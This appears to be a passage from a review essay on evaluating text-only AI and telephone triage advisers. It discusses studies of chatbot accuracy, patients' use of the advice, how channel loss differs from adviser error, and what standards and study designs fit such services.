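GPT-4o agreed with the majority in 91.7% of decisions, and the physicians did so in 90.5%. Each physician's own vote probably counted toward the majority used as the right answer, which would have given the physicians an advantage. Some of the other four models (DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B) did much worse.

Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, which fits ChatGPT Health's over-triage of home-care patients. An AI adviser with good overall accuracy could therefore still add to clinics' workload. Some models also failed to recommend care that the physicians thought necessary.

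The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the patients' descriptions. Some rewrites changed or removed the patient's gender, and others made the tone more emotional or more uncertain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16 when the language was more colourful. A text-only adviser has only the patient's wording to judge from and may give it too much weight.

Because a rewrite can accidentally change how ill the patient sounds, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on these cases, while DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B lost 14 and 13. The physicians' average barely changed, but selecting cases by their unchanged majority view almost guaranteed that. The models' losses are harder to dismiss. All five models are older, and their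 companies have replaced GPT-4o and several of the others, so the size of these losses may not hold for current models.

Nurses provide a closer comparison for an advice line. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, gave GPT-5.2 a set of 566 short notes like those a triage nurse writes during a call. For each note, the model had to choose a disposition from an American set of nursing guidelines. It chose the right one for 47% of the notes and an overly urgent one for 44%.

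The researchers then built software that made the same model follow the guidelines. It picked the relevant guideline and answered each of its questions from the note. A fixed rule then took the disposition from the most urgent question answered yes. Accuracy rose to 95%, and over-triage fell to 2%. On a subset of 50 notes, the software scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%.

These scores measure how faithfully an adviser follows one set of guidelines. The organisation that owns the guidelines wrote each note to test a particular question in them. GPT-5.2 had not seen those questions when it worked alone, so some of its "errors" may have been sensible advice that broke an unfamiliar rule. Even so, the model and the notes were the same in both tests, so missing sight or sound cannot explain the gap between 47% and 95%. Developers can apparently reduce over-triage a great deal by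 giving a model a protocol. However, the model did not have to question a caller, because the notes already contained what a nurse would have found out.

### When members of the public have to use the advice

People may still make poor decisions when they consult an AI adviser that answers complete vignettes well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one of ten medical scenarios and chose what to do, on a five-level scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario.

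The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Participants could complete two scenarios, and each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. GPT-4o chose the right disposition in 64.7% of these trials, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%, for an average of 56.3%. In every group that used a model, participants chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

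The models helped people even less with identifying what was wrong. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of trials. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times those participants' odds of naming one.

Conversations failed in several ways. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and more of the symptoms came up later in only 7 of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Participants often ignored good suggestions. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of its conversations, roughly twice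 as often as participants named one in their final answers. The headline figures alone do not show how much each failure contributed to the drop of at least 12 percentage points in correct dispositions.

The participants were not ill and were describing someone else's symptoms from a page. A person in pain may notice more, or be too frightened to type clearly. The three models date from 2024, and the newer ones that have replaced them might ask better questions or explain their advice more clearly. The trial therefore cannot show how people would fare with a current chatbot, but it still shows that a model's vignette score can be a poor guide to what happens when someone uses it.

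Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models. These simulated users scored better than the humans, and their results correlated only weakly with the human results. This is a reason to be cautious about any interactive test that uses simulated patients.

### Tests that allow the model to ask

A single-message test can at least check whether a model asks for more information when it needs it. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) took 500 cases from published medical conversations and questions and revealed each in up to three stages. The right action at each stage was to ask for information or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 stages, first with only the patient's words and then with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action.

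When asking was the right action, the models did it only 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away. These results agree with the smaller test of clarifying questions described earlier.

The table shows two kinds of error for four of the models. "Unnecessary care" means the model recommended seeing a professional when it should have asked a question or suggested self-care.

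| Model | Urgent cases missed, no instruction | Urgent cases missed, with instruction | Unnecessary care, no instruction | Unnecessary care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

One short instruction made three of these models more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less cautious. For GPT-5.5, it reduced missed urgent cases from 8 to 5 out of 51 and raised unnecessary care by 14 percentage points. Like the NHS Pathways update in Yorkshire, the instruction seems to have changed the model's caution more than its judgement.

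The scoring may understate how often the models asked questions. When asked about dizziness, GPT-5.5's chat version first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then listed reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked questions. Even a mixed answer like this had to go into one category. The researchers also capped the length of answers, which may have affected about 9% of them and could have cut off questions at the end. GPT-5.5 was one of the models tested, and it also drafted the cases and sorted the answers, but its score was not unusually high.

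More importantly, nobody answered the questions the models did ask. *CARE-BENCH* measures whether a model asks at the right time, but not whether it asks the right question or uses the answer well.

*Guideline-as-Oracle* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested all three by having models act as a telephone nurse for eye problems. A language model played the caller, using a profile based on one of 201 descriptions that real people had posted online. The nurse model had to question the caller and then classify the problem as emergency, urgent or routine.

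A fairly small model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) chose the right level for 61.7% of cases but recognised only 4 of the 42 emergencies. Calling every case routine would have been right for 56% of cases. After the researchers trained the model on 3,000 artificial conversations, with right answers taken from a table of rules based on American eye doctors' guidance, it chose the right level for 74.1% of cases and recognised 29 of the 42 emergencies. None of seven general-purpose systems beat it on both measures.

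The caller and the channel were the same before and after training, so the original model could have caught the 25 extra emergencies from conversation alone. The remaining 13 misses are harder to interpret. Some eye emergencies may be impossible to recognise without an examination, but the trained model may also have asked poor questions or judged the answers badly.

The 69% probably also overstates how well the model would do with new patients. Wang and colleagues used the same 201 cases to revise their rules and choose their model, and they decided the right answers themselves, without an independent panel of clinicians. Their score therefore measures how well the model follows their own policy. The use of simulated callers is another weakness, because simulated users predicted human results poorly in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

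### Google's chatbot with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a chatbot that could ask its own questions, with real patients. Google built AMIE and ran the study with a Boston hospital. The Lancet published the results in October 2026, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

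Between April and November 2025, 100 adults typed messages to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what they had told it and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since released newer models.

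The analysis covered the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 patients (90%). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and was the first for 55.

The records were not fully independent of the chatbot, because the clinic gave each patient's clinician the conversation and AMIE's list before the appointment. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. If AMIE's list influenced the clinician, it could also have influenced the diagnosis that later counted as correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients, but that may be because they had more obvious illnesses.

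Other doctors rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinicians without being told which were AMIE's. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE had only the typed conversation, while the clinicians also had the appointment. This makes AMIE's result impressive as a test of reasoning from text, but the researchers hid AMIE's plans from the patients, so no patient acted on them.

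The study is much weaker evidence about triage. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so AMIE had little chance to miss an emergency. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language was not English. Patients had to use a computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

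A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk. No doctor did, but even for patients like these, 100 conversations without a stop are compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 3%.

Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervising doctors added something in three conversations. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number at up to six in the published study. In one of the three, the doctor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. In another, the doctor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In the third, the doctor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. Someone using a similar chatbot alone at home would have had no doctor to ask that question or give that advice.

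## How can channel loss be told apart from model error?

Suppose two people type the same words to an adviser and would answer every further question the same way, but need different care. No adviser who has only their words can treat both correctly. If an adviser in the same room could have told them apart, the resulting mistake is channel loss in the strict sense. If instead a question nobody asked would have drawn different answers from them, the mistake is adviser error, even though it happened over text.

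Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) call patients with identical records "observationally indistinguishable" in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. No model that uses only the record can tell these patients apart, however large or well trained it is.

### One hundred people with the same complaint

Suppose 100 people type "My chest has felt tight since this morning", and eight of them are having a heart attack. An adviser who has only this message must give everyone the same advice or choose at random whom to send to hospital. Sending everyone catches all eight heart attacks and causes 92 unnecessary trips. Sending nobody misses all eight. Sending a random quarter catches, on average, two heart attacks and causes 23 unnecessary trips.

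The adviser can therefore only choose a threshold, the level of risk at which to send someone in. Skill helps a little, because a poor adviser may think the risk is 1% when it is 8%, but once the adviser knows the risk, more skill with the same words does not help. At 8%, sending everyone in is worthwhile if missing a heart attack is more than 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary trip (92 divided by 8).

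Suppose the adviser asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw, and six of the eight and 23 of the other 92 say yes. An adviser in the same room could also record the heart's electrical activity. The table compares the three situations at the same level of over-triage.

| What the adviser knows | Heart attacks caught (of 8) | Others sent to hospital (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| The first message only | 2 | 23 |
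| The message and the answer about spreading pain | 6 | 23 |
| The answers, an examination and a heart recording | 7 | 23 |

If no other typed question would help, the text channel loses one of the eight patients. An adviser who never asks about spreading pain loses four more, which is adviser error. Nobody identifies the eighth patient. A study comparing the adviser who doesn't ask with the one in the room would find a difference of five patients, and could easily attribute all five to typing.

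### Five ways to judge the same patients

Researchers could separate these losses by having the same patients assessed in five ways. In the invented figures below, every assessor is assumed to over-triage equally often.

| Who assesses the patient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Clinician in person | 85% |
| Clinician by telephone | 78% |
| Clinician by text | 75% |
| Model given a complete history | 80% |
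| Model exchanging messages with the patient | 65% |

The 7-point drop from the first row to the second measures what clinicians lose when they cannot see, touch or measure the patient. The next drop, of 3 points, measures the effect of losing voice contact, minus any benefit of typing. The model in the last row uses the same channel as the clinicians in the third, so its 10-point deficit relative to them is model error. Together, these differences make up the 20-point gap between the model and in-person care.

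In the fourth row, the model works from a complete history, meaning every relevant fact the patient could report, collected by an expert interviewer, without examination findings. It scores 15 points higher this way than when it has to gather the facts itself, so the conversation is its main weakness. It also reaches 80%, compared with the clinicians' 75%, so typed facts can support better triage than the clinicians achieved. Some of the accuracy clinicians lose by moving to text would then come from their own errors, either asking too little or misjudging the answers.

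A different clinician would have to carry out each assessment of a patient, and the order should be random because patients may tell their story better the second time. The patients should already be at a clinic or hospital, as in the Belgian study of walk-in patients, so that nobody relies on the remote advice. Each assessor should also rate risk on a fine scale, so that researchers can compare sensitivity at the same specificity.

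None of the studies described so far includes all five assessments. The Boston study of AMIE, Google's chatbot, comes closest with real patients, because the same people typed to the chatbot and later saw a clinician. But the clinicians had AMIE's conversation and could also use the patient's medical records, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this favoured them. (In 16 of 60 survey responses, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read the conversation beforehand.)

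Each side was meant to work in its natural setting, which suits a comparison of two services but changes the adviser and the channel together. The two sets of diagnoses were similar in quality. This could mean that an examination added little for these patients, or that it added a lot and AMIE made up for the lack of one by reasoning better.

### Twelve points lost between model and user

The trial by Bean and colleagues approximates the last two rows of the table. When given the full scenario, the three models chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time, at least 12 percentage points more often than the members of the public who used them.

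Participants had the scenario in front of them and could have typed all of it, so none of this was channel loss in the strict sense. The doctors who set the right answers also worked from a written scenario, so no answer depended on seeing or hearing a patient. For the same reason, when the models had the full scenario and their answers were counted as wrong, in about 44% of trials, the cause must be model error or a questionable answer from the doctors.

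Results from language models that stood in for participants support this. These simulated participants chose correctly 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models did when given the full scenario. The evidence is not conclusive, because the simulated participants also had the scenario and might have chosen correctly without any advice.

The loss was much larger for some models than others. GPT-4o's users scored more than 20 points below the model itself, while Llama 3's users scored about 5 points below theirs, a gap that could be due to chance. Users of all three models scored about the same, so a model with better judgement would not necessarily have helped them more.

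The published figures do not show where in the conversation the loss occurred for dispositions, but they do for a second task, in which participants had to name a relevant medical condition.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model during the conversation (average of three) | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

About 26 points were lost before the model gave a good suggestion, and at least 34 more between the suggestion and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants' final answers were right 39% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

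The first loss is at least partly adviser error. As Bean and colleagues point out, doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and a model that advises the public needs the same skill. The second loss is harder to assign, because a model could state its main conclusion more clearly, but some users will still ignore it.

### Had NHS 111 reached the limit of the telephone?

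Marincowitz and colleagues suggested that NHS 111's results in Yorkshire "may reflect the best accuracy that could be achieved" without measurements. If they are right, all 310 missed patients were missed either because of channel loss or because nobody could have identified them at the time.

Some evidence fits the idea that channel loss limits the service's accuracy. The service was about as accurate as emergency department triage, and the vital-signs score NEWS2 had only a small advantage. The June 2020 software update also mostly made the service more cautious, as one would expect if it was already as accurate as the channel allowed. But the update would have had the same effect if both versions of the software asked equally poor questions.

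The callers' ages are strong evidence against the suggestion. Only about a quarter of all callers were 61 or older, whereas about three-quarters of those who died or needed organ support were 63 or older. Calculated from these published quartiles, a rule that marked only callers aged 63 or over as urgent would have had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 76%, compared with 74% and 62% for NHS 111. Age, which almost any caller can state, would therefore have predicted the outcome better than the whole telephone assessment did.

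Nobody should run a service on age alone. The rule would miss every seriously ill caller under 63, including people struggling to breathe who might have had the most to gain from treatment. Older people are also more likely to die of any cause within 30 days, so the rule partly predicts death rather than the need for an ambulance. But an adviser who combined age with symptoms and other illnesses in the best possible way would predict this outcome at least as well as age alone does. By the measure the researchers chose, NHS 111 was therefore not predicting as well as it could have.

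The service's neglect of diabetes and repeat calls also suggests that the telephone was not the only source of error. Variation between advisers elsewhere supports this, because when several groups perform differently over the same telephone, at most the best group can have done as well as the telephone allows.

Marincowitz and colleagues also cite a review in which ambulance dispatch gave the most urgent priority to between 78% and 95.6% of time-critical conditions. That is better than NHS 111's 74%, but the conditions were different, and specificity in those studies ranged from 15.4% to 83.8%, so greater caution may explain some of the difference.

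A narrower version of the suggestion is more plausible. Even an excellent adviser who heard that a caller was diabetic might have drawn the wrong conclusion, given what doctors knew about diabetes and Covid-19 in March 2020.

### Different advisers with the same words

A cheaper test is to give two advisers the same transcripts. Any difference in their accuracy must then come from the advisers.

Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, did this with real calls to Copenhagen's helpline. Software transcribed the recordings, and a second program, trained on earlier calls, used the transcripts to decide whether each call was about a stroke. The test covered 344,030 calls from 2021, 757 of them about strokes.

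| | Call-takers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes recognised | 52.7% | 63.0% |
| Other calls wrongly marked as stroke | 0.57% | 0.42% |
| Share of stroke alerts that were correct | 17.1% | 24.9% |

The program missed fewer strokes and raised fewer false alarms, so it did not do better simply by flagging more calls. The calls apparently contained enough information to identify at least 10 percentage points more of the strokes than the call-takers did, so missing those strokes was adviser error.

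But the transcripts also included the call-taker's words, and the program's strongest indicator of stroke was the word "ambulance". When a call-taker heard slurred speech and mentioned an ambulance, that sound affected the transcript, so the program may have benefited indirectly from the caller's voice. It also depended on the call-taker to ask the questions. The comparison used the problem that call-takers recorded, not the action they took, and some may have sent an ambulance under another label. Several of the researchers worked for Corti, an AI company.

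An earlier test of AMIE, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), separated how well it questions patients from how well it interprets their answers. Actors playing 149 patients each had one typed conversation with AMIE and one with a primary care doctor, and AMIE was more likely than the doctors to list the right diagnosis. AMIE then made diagnoses from the doctors' conversations. It did about as well as with its own conversations, and better than the doctors who had asked the questions.

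The doctors had apparently obtained the necessary facts but interpreted them less well than the model did. Neither the doctors nor the model could see the patient, so the channel does not explain the difference. But another language model graded the answers in this part of the study, and the doctors were working in an unfamiliar way, since few consult by text chat. The study also measured diagnosis, not urgency.

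Clinicians judged urgency far better than models did from the same text. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* compares three clinicians with six models on 50 written conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. Both groups received each conversation in stages and could choose an urgency level at any stage. The clinicians' agreement with the correct levels, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model's was 0.30.

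The models had the facts. On a larger set of cases, they had scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record instead of a conversation. Removing later parts of a conversation hardly changed their answers, even though two of the models could list the warning signs in those parts when asked. They had based their decisions mostly on the patient's opening complaint.

The size of that gap is less certain. Language models wrote the 50 conversations from records with a known urgency level. The test set had similar numbers of cases at each level, which makes a high kappa easier to achieve. The clinicians agreed with the answers far more closely than two nurses usually agree about a real patient, so the conversations may have been unusually clear.

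A study can also vary both the information and the adviser. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) compares a model with doctors on emergency department cases at three points: triage, the first assessment by a doctor, and admission. The model outperformed the doctors. In this design, an adviser's improvement from one point to another shows the value of the new information, and the gap between advisers at the same point shows the difference in their judgement. Even the triage information differs from a message sent from home, because hospital staff have already met the patient.

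None of these studies isolates the effect of hearing the caller's voice. To do that, researchers could give some clinicians recordings of calls and others only the transcripts, then compare both groups' decisions with what happened to the patients.

### Finding information that the words leave out

Tests that give everyone the same transcript can reveal adviser error, but they cannot measure channel loss, because nobody in them has more than the words. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a way to look for the missing information. Suppose an algorithm has the recorded facts about a patient, and an expert has those facts and also unrecorded information, such as the patient's appearance. If the expert's judgement predicts outcomes among patients whose recorded facts are identical, the expert must be using something outside the record.

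Alur and colleagues applied this idea to 3,617 emergency department patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient, and could use a standard risk score based on nine facts. The researchers sorted 80% of the patients into 669 groups, so that patients in the same group had identical values for all nine. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still tended to predict which patients would come to harm, which suggests that the doctors knew something the nine facts left out.

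Most groups contained just a handful of patients, so the researchers could not tell which kinds of patient benefited from the doctors' extra knowledge. They also compared patients with the same total score, which gave them larger groups, and again found that the doctors' decisions were informative. That comparison is weaker evidence of missing information, because patients can reach the same total in different ways and the doctors may simply have weighed the nine facts better than the score did.

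Risk scores were nevertheless about as accurate as the doctors overall. A doctor with extra information can still do no better than a formula, because the doctor makes other mistakes. Channel loss and differences in judgement can cancel out in the same way, so a text-only AI adviser could match clinicians who examine their patients even if the examination is useful.

Researchers could use this method for typed triage by checking whether nurses who have met the patients can predict which of those who typed the same answers will become seriously ill. This would work best with fixed questionnaires. Free-text messages are almost never identical, so researchers would have to group patients by the model's estimate of their risk. A positive result might then show only that the nurses had better judgement than the model.

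### Why the parts do not simply add up

Some of the patients a text-only adviser misses could have been identified either by better questions or by sight. Suppose it misses ten urgent patients. Three could have been identified only by better questions, two only by sight, and four by either. One of those four might be a breathless person whom a nurse could see gasping, but who would also have said, if asked, that they couldn't finish a sentence. The tenth patient would have been missed regardless. Better questions would then save seven patients and sight would save six, which adds up to 13 because four patients are counted twice. Whether those four count as channel loss or adviser error depends on which remedy the researchers consider first.

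Combining two good advisers does not necessarily produce better results. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition* describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen in which a program analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests.

The program recognised more than 85% of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, which was more than the dispatchers recognised, and it was faster. But *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that the program's alerts did not increase the number the dispatchers recognised, so a program can have the right answer without making the service more accurate.

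An adviser can also get more information through text by asking for it. In the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 9% of the models' free-text replies asked the patient to take a measurement before deciding. Someone with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home and could type in the reading. The vignettes without measurements left that reading out, so comparing them with the full versions overstates how much information is unavoidably lost over text.

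Photographs have a similar effect. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that could use images sent in the chat. Diagnostic accuracy improved by similar amounts for AMIE and for doctors when they used the image well. An estimate of channel loss therefore applies only to patients with particular equipment, such as a thermometer, a glucose meter or a camera.

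Finally, mistakes in the reference standard can make any adviser look worse, and they also distort the gap between two advisers. Suppose the standard gives a random 10% of patients the wrong label, urgent instead of not urgent or the reverse. An in-person adviser who is right 90% of the time will appear right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A text adviser who is right 80% of the time will appear right 74% of the time, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.

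Non-random errors in the reference standard can bias the comparison in either direction. If a doctor who examined the patient sets the standard, other clinicians who examine the patient may share that doctor's mistakes, which makes text look worse than it is. If a panel sets the standard from the typed answers, as in the Swiss test of SMASS pathfinder, most of the channel loss disappears from the results.

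Researchers can check how doubtful their labels are. For *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, two emergency physicians reviewed 50 cases without knowing the urgency levels the nurses or models had chosen, and a third settled disagreements. In the audit by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a physician reviewed 15 contested answers and chose a disposition within the benchmark's accepted range for only six of them. On cases like the other nine, a model could lose marks for advice that a competent doctor would also have given.

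## What standard should a text-only AI adviser have to meet?

An accuracy figure is good or bad only in comparison with something else. Suppose a chatbot recognises 75% of seriously ill people. It falls far short of a perfect adviser and somewhat short of average emergency department triage, but it matches NHS 111 in Yorkshire. For someone who would otherwise have done nothing, it might be a large improvement. Whoever approves the chatbot must decide which comparison matters.

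### Perfect accuracy

The case for demanding perfection is that any missed heart attack can kill the patient. Also, if a product only has to match fallible humans, its developer has little reason to keep improving it once it does.

But no adviser could meet this standard for every patient. Some people are fairly well when they ask for advice and deteriorate days later, and others are seriously ill but type the same words as someone with a harmless illness. An adviser could avoid missing anyone only by sending everyone to hospital. Mistakes in the reference standard would also make a perfect adviser appear to fail.

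It is reasonable to expect near-perfection on a short list of emergencies that patients can describe in plain words, such as a face that has suddenly drooped on one side. A typed description contains everything the adviser needs in these cases, so a miss would be the model's error. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about four textbook emergencies. Even if those had been 128 unrelated cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3%, and variants of four cases are weaker evidence. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 differently worded emergencies without a miss, which is feasible because no patients have to take part.

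### In-person care

In-person care is the natural baseline when a chatbot replaces an appointment. A patient with abdominal pain who gets typed advice instead of seeing a GP loses the physical examination, however well the model reasons from the text it has.

This standard is too strict to apply to all remote advice. If using the telephone lowers sensitivity by 5 to 10 percentage points, even a line staffed by excellent nurses would fail, and closing it would not give its callers a doctor at night. In-person triage also varies so much that a developer could choose an easy benchmark. At the three hospitals that used the Manchester Triage System, nurses recognised from 47% to 87% of highly urgent adults.

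These objections are reasonable for people who had no realistic prospect of an appointment, but they do not apply to a service that uses a chatbot to decide who gets one.

### An existing remote service

NHS 111 and similar phone lines do nearly the same job as a text-only adviser, with nearly the same information. Because neither can see the patient, comparing them removes most of the effect of that limitation. The remaining differences are that the text-only adviser can't hear the patient's voice and that the advisers themselves differ.

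One objection is that this standard is too low. NHS 111 missed about a quarter of the Yorkshire callers who became seriously ill, and a rule based on age alone would have predicted the outcome at least as well. But if an AI adviser does slightly better than the telephone line it would replace, rejecting it leaves callers with the worse service. The standard is a minimum, and a health service can still require more, for example by comparing the AI with its best nurses instead of the average call.

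A harder objection is that telephone services can call on clinicians and ambulances. Clinicians assessed 45% of NHS 111's triaged calls in 2025/26, and the service can send an ambulance while the caller is still on the line. A chatbot may only be able to tell the user to call 999. Suppose that a telephone service and a chatbot each recognise 74 of 100 seriously ill people. If the telephone service arranges the care itself and 90% of the 74 get it in time, about 67 people are helped. If the chatbot can only advise and 70% act on the advice, about 52 are. The chatbot would have to recognise 95 of the 100 to match the telephone service.

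Those percentages are invented, but they show how two services with the same sensitivity can differ in safety. The remedy is to compare whole services, including what happens after the advice. Developers can also add the missing parts, such as a button that connects the patient to a nurse. The objection is therefore serious for a chatbot that works alone, but much less so for one inside a health service. Having a clinician in reserve does not always help, though. For Ali, the diabetic man in HSSIB's report, the first stage of triage recommended an ambulance, but a clinician then advised further care at home.

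A fault in one AI model could affect every user, whereas nurses make different mistakes. NHS Pathways already carries this risk, because it is a single program and a gap in its questions affects callers all over England. In both cases, one correction can fix the fault everywhere.

### What people would do without the adviser

Many people who type their symptoms into a chatbot would never have rung a nurse, so the standard for them should be whether they make better decisions with it than they would have made alone. An adviser could meet that standard even if it is less accurate than NHS 111, and might fail to meet it despite an excellent vignette score. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group chose the right disposition at least as often as the people who used a model.

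This baseline is lowest where care is hardest to get, so it could justify giving the worst advice to the people with the fewest alternatives. In workshops for the Health Foundation, an independent health charity, 78 members of the public helped to develop five principles for regulating medical AI. One was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). (The MHRA, or Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, regulates medical devices in the UK.)

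An average can hide that kind of harm. The invented figures below are for 1,000 seriously ill people who all switch to the same chatbot.

| What they would have done otherwise | People | Got timely care without the chatbot | Got timely care with the chatbot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen a clinician in person | 300 | 255 | 210 | −45 |
| Rung a nurse | 300 | 225 | 210 | −15 |
| Waited or searched the internet | 400 | 160 | 280 | +120 |
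| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 700 | +60 |

With the chatbot, 60 more people get timely care overall, but people who would have seen or spoken to a clinician do worse. A service could keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss by offering the chatbot only to people in the bottom group and leaving the others on their usual route. But the service can't reliably tell the groups apart, and a chatbot that answers at once will attract people from all of them.

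It is also hard to observe what people would have done without the adviser, because those who stay at home and don't seek advice leave no record. A randomised trial can measure this by offering the adviser to some people and not to others.

This last baseline seems the right one for deciding whether to introduce a service, provided that the results are broken down by what people would otherwise have used. It measures the difference the service makes, but it is a poor test of the model itself, because a weak model can look good compared with no help at all. The fairest comparison for testing the model is with a skilled clinician who exchanges messages with similar patients.

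### Running a fair comparison

Vainio and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on telephone triage and found no framework that properly covered patients' experience, health outcomes and cost together. They identified 13 performance indicators, including the accuracy of the decision, whether patients followed the advice, what care they used afterwards and whether they went into hospital. A health service might want to use such measures to compare an AI adviser with its telephone line.

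The service first has to make the groups of patients comparable, most reliably by choosing at random who is offered the chatbot. If patients choose, the chatbot will probably attract younger and healthier people and look safer than it is. The researchers should count everyone who was offered the chatbot, including people who refused it or stopped partway. Otherwise the chatbot would look safer if the hardest cases dropped out. Where randomisation is impossible, the researchers can match patients on age, complaint and existing illnesses, but they cannot account for unrecorded differences this way.

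Next, both advisers should rate risk on a graded scale, so that the researchers can compare sensitivity at equal specificity. Suppose the chatbot has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 50%, and the nurses have 78% and 65%. If raising the chatbot's cut-off to bring its specificity to 65% lowers its sensitivity to 72%, the chatbot is less accurate than the nurses. The researchers should set that cut-off on an earlier group of patients, because choosing it after seeing the results would overstate the chatbot's accuracy.

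Wherever possible, researchers should judge the advice against what happened to the patients. Deaths, organ support and emergency operations are good outcomes to use, and researchers need death registrations as well as hospital records to find people who died at home. Reporting events within three days separately from those within 30 days would help to show which patients were probably already ill when they asked for advice. For complaints that rarely lead to such events, a panel can judge the cases, but it should see the later medical notes and review a random sample of the patients whom nobody flagged. In the Swiss test of SMASS pathfinder, most patients' cases never received this kind of review.

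An evaluation should report over-triage even if preventing deaths is the service's main priority. NHS 111 takes 19.9 million calls a year, so one more unnecessary hospital visit per 100 calls would mean about 199,000 more visits a year.

Researchers need to track repeat contacts across every service, including GPs, pharmacies, NHS 111 and 999. In the ESTEEM trial, telephone triage increased patients' contacts with care. The blogger amcunningham72 argues in *Digital Triage in General Practice* that similar logic applies to online triage, where an extra step could also add work. A second contact can mean that the first advice failed, or that the patient sensibly came back after getting worse. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by checking whether the second adviser raised the urgency and whether the first had told the patient what to watch for.

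Finally, the researchers have to record the advice on the screen, what the patient took it to mean, and where the patient went. The advice alone is not enough, because chatbots often make their advice depend on something the patient has to check.

### How many patients does it take?

A small study can rule out only high rates of harm. Suppose that none of the 98 patients analysed in Google's clinic study had come to serious harm through bad advice. If the true rate of harm were 3%, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.97 to the power of 98, or about 5%, so a rate of about 3% would still be compatible with the result. As a rule of thumb, when a study finds no cases of harm, the upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of patients.

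For comparison, 1.3% of the Yorkshire callers with a non-urgent disposition died or needed organ support. By the same rule, about 230 patients without an event would be enough to rule out a rate that high. But this is an unreliable way to prove safety, because an adviser with half that rate, 0.65%, would have no events among 230 patients only 22% of the time.

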